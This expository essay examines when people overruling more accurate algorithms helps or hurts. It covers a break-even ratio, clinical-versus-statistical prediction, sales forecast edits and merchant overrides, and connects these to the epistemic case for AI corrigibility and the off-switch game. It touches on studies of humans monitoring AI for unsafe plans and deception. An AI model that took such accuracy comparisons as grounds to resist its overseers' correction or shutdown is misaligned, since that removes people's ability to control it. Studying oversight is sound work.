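# When people overrule more accurate algorithms, and what this implies for AI systems that defer to human overseers

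## What counts as an override, and when one improves accuracy

In many fields an algorithm predicts or decides and a person makes the final decision. A judge reads a defendant's risk score before setting bail, a planner adjusts a program's sales forecast, and a radiologist checks a model's reading of a chest X-ray before signing the report. "Algorithm" here means any fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a prediction or a choice, from a scoring formula a clerk could work out by hand to a chess engine or a large language model. Institutions usually keep the person in charge as a safeguard, and legislators have begun to write that safeguard into law. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, the powers of a high-risk system's overseers include the power to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

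Letting people correct a system works as a safeguard if they remove more errors than they add. This is plausible when the system errs more often than its supervisors do, but in several fields the system is measurably more accurate than they are. We can partly work out by arithmetic whether their corrections then add more errors than they remove, and this gives a standard for judging the evidence from each field.

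### Overrides and the three conditions to compare

A person overrides an algorithm when they have the final say and replace or block its output. A planner who raises a forecast overrides it, and so does an operator who halts a system before it acts. Someone who reads the output and agrees with it does not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, treats the choice to override as part of detecting errors, in which the overseer has to notice that the system is behaving badly and then decide whether to step in. Under this framework, oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as those from the AI.

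To see whether overrides help, a researcher must compare how well the algorithm alone, the human alone, and the combination (a person deciding with the algorithm's output in view) perform on similar cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "synergy" to mean that the combination does better than both the human alone and the algorithm alone, and "augmentation" to mean that it does better than the human alone, however well the algorithm does. Across the 106 experiments they reviewed, they found augmentation on average, but not synergy.

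Augmentation means that people with AI help do better than people alone. It is a weaker standard than synergy, which requires the combination to beat the AI alone as well, and it is little evidence that overrides improve accuracy. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% of the time when they could see the AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Participants would have done better by accepting every prediction. All of their 14-point gain over unaided people came from following the AI, and departing from its predictions lowered their accuracy by a net four points. When the same design was used for classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but unaided people scored 81% and the combination scored 90%, so there was synergy and the overrides improved accuracy.

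A more recent experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), separates the two sources of gain. It showed people a language model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller change was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers, and a study without an algorithm-alone condition could easily have credited it to human judgement.

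Augmentation is the right thing to measure when law or ethics rules out letting the algorithm decide, because the unaided person is then the only alternative, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. But measuring it doesn't establish whether the person's corrections improved on the algorithm's output.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an algorithm choosing between two options, such as release or detain, is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person overrides a share *s* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a right output always introduces an error. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) call these corrections rescues and these errors regressions. They studied language models whose answers replace a majority vote among another set of model answers, but the accounting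 is the same when a person does the replacing. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases, which equals *se* − *f*(1 − *e*).

Wrong outputs make up a share *e* of all cases, so rescues make up *e·s*. Right outputs make up 1 − *e*, so regressions make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Hence

change in accuracy = *e·s* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

This is positive only if

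*s/f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Overrides raise accuracy only if a person is more than that many times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

If an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the break-even ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so a supervisor improves accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. A supervisor who overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones has a ratio of 8. That produces 40 rescues and 45 regressions, and the number of correct outputs falls from 900 to 895. If the supervisor overrides only 4% of the right outputs, the ratio rises to 10, regressions drop to 36, and the number correct becomes 904.

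Equivalently, more than half of the overridden outputs must have been wrong. In the first version of the example, 40 of the 85 overridden outputs were wrong (47%), and in the second, 40 of 76 were (53%). An institution that learns the true outcomes can apply this test by checking its past overrides one by one, without first estimating *s* and *f*.

The ratio rises steeply as the algorithm improves. The last column shows how many correct outputs a person who catches 40% of the errors can override before the gain in accuracy disappears.

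| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Break-even ratio | Highest tolerable *f* when *s* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were lies with help from a model that was about 90% accurate, which matches the example's starting point. Their final judgements were 76% accurate, so they made about 140 more regressions than rescues per 1,000 judgements. Even if they caught none of the model's errors, they must have rejected at least one in seven of its right answers.

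When there are more than two options, as in medical diagnosis, a person can replace a wrong output with a different wrong one. That leaves accuracy unchanged, so only the share of errors that the person both catches and corrects counts towards the left-hand side. In the version of the example that ended at 904, suppose that a quarter of the 40 well-aimed overrides swapped one wrong answer for another. The rescues drop to 30 against 36 regressions, and the total is 894. Improving accuracy is harder in such fields because a doctor who correctly suspects the algorithm is wrong also has to find the right diagnosis.

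The formula also treats all errors alike. If the errors that people catch are worse than the ones they introduce, overrides can lower accuracy and still reduce harm. The supervisor who made 40 rescues and 45 regressions reduces harm overall if the average rescue prevents more than 1.125 times the harm that the average regression causes. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that a person may be worth keeping to prevent rare but very serious mistakes. This is a fair defence of some human overrides, but it needs evidence that the rescues occur in the cases where errors do the most harm.

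### Accuracy and the choice of when to intervene

The formula does not include the supervisor's own accuracy. Someone who would get only 70% of the cases right alone can still improve on a 90% accurate algorithm by leaving most outputs alone and overriding only with good reason. If that person overrides 40 of the 100 errors and only 10 of the 900 right answers, the number of right answers rises to 930. The good reason is usually private information, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the algorithm lacks. A planner who has just heard that a customer is closing its factory should cut the forecast for that customer, even if the planner is generally poor at forecasting.

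So a finding that algorithms are more accurate than people does not, by itself, show that people should stop overriding them. Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the view that the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons altogether, but prefers the view that it should count as one reason among others. The first policy sets *s* and *f* to zero, so decisions are exactly as accurate as the algorithm. Under the second, they can be more or less accurate. Which policy is more accurate depends on whether real people clear the break-even ratio.

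Overrides can improve accuracy if people make them mainly when they are right and the model is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse held on 15.5%. Always using the committee's answer would therefore be 2.8 points less accurate than always using Sonnet's, while choosing the right answer whenever only one of them had it would reach 78.0%. The paper also tested automatic rules that picked the human or the model answer by confidence. Across 260 configurations, the best rule in each averaged 0.3 points below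 the better single source.

Raters were also no better at picking out the model's errors when they could see its work. When they saw three candidate answers from the model with reasons, committee accuracy on the items that the model got wrong was 20.6%, against 36.7% without help. On items that the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. The ratio in the formula, which is the share of the model's errors that raters corrected divided by the share of its right answers that they spoiled, was about 1.3 with help and 1.5 without. Break-even for a model this accurate is about 1.9. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish what the assistance caused. They also scored the raters against the model's standalone answers, which could differ from the advice on the screen. I still expect the pattern to recur, because advice that persuades people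 of right answers will often persuade them of wrong ones too.

Intervening less often is not enough by itself. If a person's ratio is below break-even, halving both *s* and *f* only halves the loss. A stricter threshold would help if it screened out bad overrides faster than good ones, but the evidence that thresholds do this is weak. Ma and Zhang let a less accurate model override a more accurate one only when at least five of the less accurate model's eight fresh answers agreed on an alternative, then raised the minimum to six, seven and eight. The overrides introduced more errors than they fixed at five and six, and fixed more than they introduced at seven and eight, but the net effect was too small at every setting to tell from zero.

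A more accurate algorithm is harder for a supervisor to improve by overriding it. A supervisor who overrides 40% of errors and 4% of right answers adds four correct decisions per 1,000 to a 90% accurate algorithm. With a 99% accurate algorithm, the same supervisor, with the same skill, would correct 4 of the 10 errors but spoil about 40 of the 990 right answers, reducing the number of correct decisions from 990 to about 954. Even a supervisor who caught every error would cancel the benefit by overriding about 1% of the right answers. The supervisor's skill, *s*, will also fall if the algorithm improved by using facts that only the supervisor used to know.

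The 2021 review *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* concluded that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from an algorithm. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reported that child-welfare call workers were more likely to override a displayed risk score when it was badly miscalculated.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm known to be more accurate, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named it and found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as giving an algorithm's output too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect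 as giving it too little. Automation bias tends to lower both *s* and *f*, while aversion and neglect tend to raise both. Telling supervisors to trust the system more, or to trust it less, may therefore leave the ratio about the same.

### The epistemic case for deference

The same question arises for AI systems that act with some independence. An overseer is a person with authority to correct, stop or shut down such a system, and corrigibility is the system's disposition to accept this without resisting. One argument for corrigibility, the epistemic case for deference, is that an AI should defer because its overseers are likely to be right where it is wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) mathematically model a robot that a person can switch off. The robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain what the person wants and the model assumes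 that the person chooses well. One way to test that assumption is to look at fields where people already overrule more accurate algorithms and somebody has counted the results.

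## Clinicians and parole boards against statistical formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked how professionals should use the facts about a person to make a prediction. They might need to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released, or whether a patient will improve after electroshock therapy. Parole boards, doctors and admissions committees usually made such predictions by thinking the case over, which Meehl called the clinical method. The statistical method puts the facts into an equation or a table, so anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer.

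Meehl distinguished the kind of data used in a prediction from the method of combining them. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula just as a test score can, and a clinician can combine test scores informally. Meehl asked which method predicts better from the same facts. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same data, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. It also guards against overfitting, usually by testing the formula on new cases, because a formula tends to look most accurate on the sample used to build it.

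In a 1941 study, Wittman combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations into a scale that predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, judging by figures in Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Many of the ratings were clinical impressions, so these impressions can be useful data even when clinicians combine them badly.

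### Formulas against clinicians

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest count, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl's summary of the same studies counted a win only when the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly ties.

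Saying that formulas beat clinicians slightly overstates the result, because about half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because it usually costs less, but lower cost doesn't make it more accurate. The ties do look worse for the clinicians because in most of the studies they had all of the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than they did. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades from an aptitude score, a high-school record, interviews, personality scores and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only the first two did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Training and experience made little difference across the 136 studies, and Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews.

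*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), a later and narrower review, drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. It also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, though the size of the advantage varied with what was being predicted, where the data came from, the type of formula and how much information was available. In the most stringent set of studies, with 48 effect sizes, the advantage in accuracy was 13%. Of those 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician, according to the tally in Recht (2025), *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

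The Pennsylvania parole study, which Dawes and colleagues use as their opening example, shows that human judgement and statistical formulas may both predict poorly. Carroll and colleagues followed up prisoners whom the state's parole interviewers had rated on their prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. The parole board made 743 final decisions, granted parole in 84.7% of them, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. Within a year about a quarter of those released had failed, for example by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail, with a highest correlation of 0.06 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A model based on type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules, the kind of background facts the interviewers had also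 seen, reached 0.22, which still accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

A fair objection to this study is that the researchers could observe outcomes only for released prisoners, whom the interviewers had in effect chosen. If the interviewers kept the most dangerous people in prison, their ratings would look less informative than they were. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody has data to support this, and that critics need a new excuse of this kind for every study. The reply has some force against a critic who dismisses the whole literature, but it doesn't solve the problem with the Pennsylvania comparison, because nobody knows how the roughly 114 prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved.

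### Clinicians who see the formula

This evidence supports the claim that formulas predict at least as well as clinicians, and often better. People often confuse it with the claim that clinicians who see the formula's output and can overrule it do worse than the formula. Only the second claim is about overrides, and it doesn't follow from the first, because the break-even ratio doesn't depend on how well clinicians predict without the formula.

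Clinicians cannot avoid the question by saying that they use both methods, because the two can disagree. Grove and Meehl point out that if the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that she will do poorly, the school still has to admit or reject her.

There is much less evidence for the second claim. Dawes and colleagues say that the combination did worse than the formula alone "in the few contexts studied". They cite two experiments and a 1966 review by Sawyer. In the first experiment, published in 1968, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts' judgements were less accurate.

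Arkes, Dawes and Christensen designed the second experiment to match it, replacing psychiatry with baseball. They asked people which of several players had won a Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. The failure is striking because the break-even ratio for a 70% accurate rule is only about 2.3, and the knowledgeable group had a better chance of remembering who had won, which should have helped them judge when to depart from the rule.

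In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, Leli and Filskov (1984) gave five experienced clinicians and five interns the intelligence-test records of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. A formula that compared each person's IQ with the IQ expected from their education and occupation classified 20 of the 24 correctly (83.3%). The clinicians scored 58.3% unaided and 75.0% when shown the formula's output. The interns scored 62.5% unaided and 66.5% with the output. Both groups showed what this report calls augmentation without synergy, although neither group's improvement was statistically significant.

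Dawes and colleagues list this study among those that favour statistical prediction, but it is weak evidence against overrides. The interns did worse than the formula by a statistically significant margin, but the clinicians' shortfall was not significant. Leli and Filskov also counted a group's answer as correct only if four of its five members got it right, so a record that three clinicians classified correctly counted as an error. With the formula in view, two clinicians individually matched its score of 20 out of 24 and a third got 21, so the median clinician did as well as the formula. On 24 answers, getting one more or two fewer right than the formula could easily be luck.

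There is also a more general reason to expect clinicians' adjustments to fail. Researchers can split a person's judgements into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, and a consistent remainder that we might call intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part correlates with the outcome. If intuition is unrelated to the outcome, using it to adjust a formula that already weights the facts well only adds noise. Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* examined when a statistical model of a clinician's judgements would predict better than the clinician. Such a model keeps the clinician's weights and drops the random inconsistency.

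### The broken-leg case

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and the sociologist then learns that he has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep predicting that he'll go. A formula can't include every fact like this. Each is rare, but there may be so many of them that together they affect a good number of cases.

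Grove and Meehl consider the cast a good reason to override the formula because anyone can check that it's there and everyone knows how it affects a person's ability to go out. But a parole interviewer who senses that a prisoner has begun to reform may have misread the prisoner, and nobody knows how strongly that impression predicts behaviour after release.

An 84% chance of going means odds of 5.25 to 1, so the break-even ratio is 5.25. A new fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than 5.25 times as common on Fridays when the professor stays in as on Fridays when he goes out. The cast easily exceeds that ratio. But suppose he has complained of being tired, which he does twice as often before a night at home as before a night out. His chance of going falls to about 72%, so the best prediction is still that he'll go.

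I suspect that most of what clinicians notice is relevant to the prediction but less decisive than a leg in a cast. If so, they can overrule the formula too often without getting any fact wrong, by treating that evidence as decisive. Experience may not correct this. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians dwell on the cases where they could have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have overruled a correct prediction.

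Grove and Meehl also consider it proven that overrides are wrong on balance. Clinicians and formulas are equally accurate where they agree, so if clinicians were right in most disagreements, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they aren't. The arithmetic is sound for yes-or-no predictions, but not every disagreement is an override. A clinician who never saw the formula, or who weighted the same facts inconsistently, will disagree with it without having spotted anything special about the case. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a small number of good broken-leg overrides could be hidden among many careless disagreements. Telling clinicians to stop looking for broken legs could then make them less accurate. Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it.

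In the 1970s, the psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to screen out weak graduate applicants by grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly included any who had failed it but seemed to him to have some special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Dawes learned how the committee would have judged the applicants it rejected, but not how they would have done as students.

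### Objections to the comparisons

Some clinicians object that the studies tested the wrong clinicians, and that they themselves would do better. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician who claims to be exceptional needs a track record to show it. This seems right, particularly as experience made so little difference across the studies. Such a record would also support the rare clinician who does beat the formula. Critics also complain that researchers never drew their prediction tasks at random from all the tasks that professionals face. Dawes and colleagues accept this, but answer that the studies cover predictions ranging from bankruptcy to heart attacks, and that critics have yet to find a field where clinicians reliably outperform formulas.

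Another objection concerns how researchers judged the outcomes. In Wittman's study, the therapy staff met to decide how well each patient had done, and the original predictions may have influenced staff who knew them. Grove and Meehl think this probably happened, but it would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate, and the formula still did better. Knowing the predictions can also make clinicians look less accurate. In a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, staff may have taken precautions with the patients they thought dangerous. If the precautions prevented an attack, a correct warning would have been recorded as a false alarm. This problem arises wherever people act on their predictions before anyone records the result, and no general reply removes it.

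Clinicians did better than the formulas in eight of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight had in common, and attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Dawes and colleagues describe two medical examples. In one, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard severity score for intensive care. In the other, doctors who had seen the patients beat a formula based on Bayes' rule. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctors noticed something in person that a better formula could include, and they report that the next version, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgements.

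This is a good defence of formulas in general, but a weaker one of following the particular formula a hospital has. Until somebody adds the missing facts, the doctor has information the formula lacks, which is the main reason to let her override it. Some apparent wins may also reflect different priorities. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concluded that the differences between rules and doctors probably come from how readily each calls a result positive. If a doctor misses fewer cases than a rule but raises more false alarms, which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

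### Why formulas do so well under Meehl's rules

Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition once we limit the comparison to a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and judge predictions only by their average success.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A method that uses only the records has to treat all 100 alike. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no predictions, the best it can do is predict "no" every time and get 70 right. Anyone who switches some of those predictions to "yes", with nothing else to go on, replaces a 70% chance of being right with a 30% chance. The same holds for predictions stated as probabilities. If the penalty is the squared error, a prediction *p* for a group in which a share *q* reoffends has an average penalty of

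*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the best prediction is the group's rate of reoffending, which you can find by counting. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best method.

The argument explains why clinicians rarely beat formulas, but "almost by definition" overstates it. The best prediction depends on the rate among future cases, while a formula has only past cases, so it needs enough of them and a rate that stays the same. Recht himself warns that populations change and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. Dawes and colleagues respond to the objection that formulas are rigid by noting that people can update them from feedback, which clinicians seldom collect on their own predictions, but this helps only if institutions actually make the updates.

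The result may not hold when one of Recht's conditions isn't met. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. A fact missing from the record, like the hip cast, can also distinguish people whom the formula has to treat alike. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts, but he wanted to count how often they were right when they made exceptions.

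Recht himself objects to judging by averages, because the person affected by a decision cares about their own case. Grove and Meehl answered that a patient considering a risky operation wants to know how often it works, and would be alarmed by a surgeon who refused to say because every patient is unique. Their answer is persuasive as long as the score measures what the patient counts as success. It is less persuasive when a doctor or judge departs from the formula to gain some benefit that the score doesn't measure. Such an override would count as an error in every study described here.

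## Managers and forecasters who adjust a model's prediction

Meehl wanted to count how often people are right when they make exceptions to a formula. Companies that forecast sales routinely collect the data for such a count. Every week or month, software predicts how much of each product will sell, usually by extrapolating from past sales. Planners then meet to review the forecasts and change some of them, for instance because marketing has scheduled a promotion. The company then has the software's forecast, the edited forecast and the actual sales, so a researcher can check whether the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate.

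### Planners who edit sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared models' forecasts with planners' edited versions, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the edits made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger edits tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Planners were also much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it.

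*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the analysis, breaks the results down by the direction of the adjustment. Three of the companies were manufacturers of drugs, food and household products, and their planners edited 61% to 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer whose planners edited about a tenth of its weekly forecasts. The errors below are the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales, and the means exclude the most extreme values.

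| Forecasts that planners edited | Mean error, software | Mean error, edited | Median error, software | Median error, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the mean error, for the retailer and the manufacturers alike. Raising a forecast doubled the retailer's errors. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the mean, because a few very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements.

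Unlike a change to a yes-or-no decision, an edit to a numerical forecast can be partly right. It improves the forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between the original forecast and the outcome. If the software forecasts sales of 100 units and customers buy 120, raising the forecast to 110 or 130 halves the error. Raising it to 140 leaves the error at 20 units, and raising it further makes the error larger.

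Planners broke both parts of this rule more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward edits went in the wrong direction, against 28% of downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%. The upward edits were also too big. The forecasts that manufacturers' planners raised went from a median of 9.8% too low to a median of 9.4% too high. The planners had picked the right products but raised the forecasts by about twice as much as they should have. The forecasts that the retailer's planners raised already had a median error of zero, so there was typically nothing to correct, and they ended up 39% too high. By contrast, when the manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts, they turned a median excess of 14% into a shortfall of about 2%.

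Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the difference to optimism and some of it to the planners' other aims. One manufacturer preferred to forecast too high, and the retailer's planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the amount they expected to sell. Planners also can't lower a forecast below zero, but they can raise it without limit. The researchers' error measure probably exaggerates the difference, because it divides the error by actual sales. If the forecast is 100 and sales are 50, the error is 100%, but if sales are 150, it is only 33%. Forecasting too high therefore produces a larger percentage error than forecasting too low by the same number of units, which magnifies both the benefit of sensible cuts and the harm from unnecessary increases. However, planners also adjusted in the right direction more often when lowering forecasts, and the error measure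 doesn't affect that result.

Planners tend to make big changes when they have strong evidence and small ones when they are unsure, so big changes are more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast by more than the typical amount, sales fell below the software's forecast 79% of the time, compared with 63% for smaller cuts. Sales exceeded the software's forecast after 74% of larger increases and 55% of smaller ones. At the retailer, only 36% of small increases were in the right direction, which is worse than chance.

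Fildes and colleagues tested whether blocking small edits would make forecasts more accurate, a remedy similar to the high threshold for overriding that Grove and Meehl recommended. They cancelled the smallest half of the edits in data they had held back from the main analysis, and it didn't help. The mean error rose from 29.8% to 36.0% where the manufacturers' planners had lowered forecasts, because many of the small cuts were in the right direction but too cautious. The error hardly changed where the retailer's planners had raised forecasts, because most of the harm to accuracy came from the large increases.

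These companies are an imperfect test of what happens when people overrule a more accurate algorithm, because their software was poor. At the retailer, assuming that each week's sales would match the previous week's was more accurate on average than the software or the planners. Some edits may have succeeded because the software was bad, rather than because the forecasters had special knowledge of the market.

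Planners' edits seem to help less when the software is better. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European retailer in 2019. They found the same asymmetry, with large increases common and often inaccurate, and large cuts rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the edits didn't improve accuracy.

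### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

Researchers can't tell from records of past edits what would have happened if the company had followed the software, at least where a decision affects the outcome. A shop that removes a product, for example, never learns how much of it customers would have bought. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. An American car parts retailer had built a tool that used data such as local car registrations, weather and sales history to flag poorly performing products for removal from particular stores. The company's merchants could overrule the tool and keep the product, and they did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's account of the trial, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

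The retailer wanted to know whether the merchants had useful information the tool lacked or were just stubborn. For 12 months it honoured their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, where it removed the flagged products as the tool advised. It chose the stores at random, so the difference in profit between the two groups measures the effect of the overrides, which reduced profit by 5.77%.

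For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products, for which the tool did better. New parts have little sales history for the tool to learn from, but merchants could learn about early demand from the manufacturers. Manufacturers see this demand because dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy parts directly from them. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants talk to these manufacturers all the time. This kind of private information justifies an override, but the merchants mistakenly applied their judgement just as freely to products about which they had none.

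Human involvement can make forecasts for new products worse. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. The researchers randomly assigned each product to a fully automated machine-learning forecast, to one with people involved in two of the six forecasting steps, or to one with people involved in all six, though they capped the number of products in the last group to limit the forecasters' workload. For products less than six months old, full human involvement more than doubled the error compared with full automation. For established products, it halved the error of forecasts made 13 weeks ahead but made no significant difference two weeks ahead, when involving people in two steps worked best.

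Both kinds of new product leave an algorithm with little data, but the two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what people know. The car-parts merchants could ask suppliers who had already seen the demand. Forecasters of a new consumer product may have had no such source, in which case they were guessing too. People's roles also differed, since Revilla and colleagues' forecasters took part throughout the process instead of deciding whether to accept a finished recommendation.

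*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in the same industry, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could edit the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their edits raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. These merchants changed only a prediction, and the algorithm still calculated the stock from it, whereas those in the earlier experiment replaced the algorithm's decision. This may help explain the different results, since the merchants could contribute what they knew without having to weigh it against everything else that affects the stocking decision. But the experiments differed in other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

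Kesavan and colleagues' *Web Appendix* to the paper also shows how much people have to know before their edits reduce error. Let *e* be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *d* be the merchant's edit. The error after editing is *e* + *d*, so the squared error changes by

(*e* + *d*)² − *e*² = *d*² + 2*ed*

The first term is never negative, so it can only add to the error. The second term is negative when the edit goes against the error, for example when the merchant lowers a forecast that was too high. If edits are unrelated to the errors, the second term averages out to zero and only the first remains. Edits improve accuracy on average only if the second term is negative and larger in size than the first, which is the "less than twice the gap" rule applied to many forecasts at once. The break-even ratio is the equivalent rule for yes-or-no decisions.

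In this experiment, the edits reduced the variance of the forecast error by a net 1,768. They added 2,361, but their relationship with the algorithm's errors removed about 4,130. Merchants who knew half as much could have made edits of the same size and increased the error, despite having some real information.

The gains were also very uneven. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the total benefit and the top fifth for 97%, while edits reduced profit in three of the lower-margin tenths. Merchants edited 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones, so they intervened about as often where it did no good. For established products as a whole, the edits barely changed the squared error but raised profits on those with high margins, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the merchants' contribution here.

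### Recruiters who hired against a job test

Employers face a similar problem to the car-parts retailer's, because they never see how rejected applicants would have worked out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, partly solved this problem in a study of 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm graded them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the grades but could hire whomever they preferred. The study mainly measured success by how long people stayed, since half left within about three months and the firms spent the first weeks on paid training.

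The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hiring with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This gain from augmentation shows that the grades contained useful information and that at least some recruiters used it.

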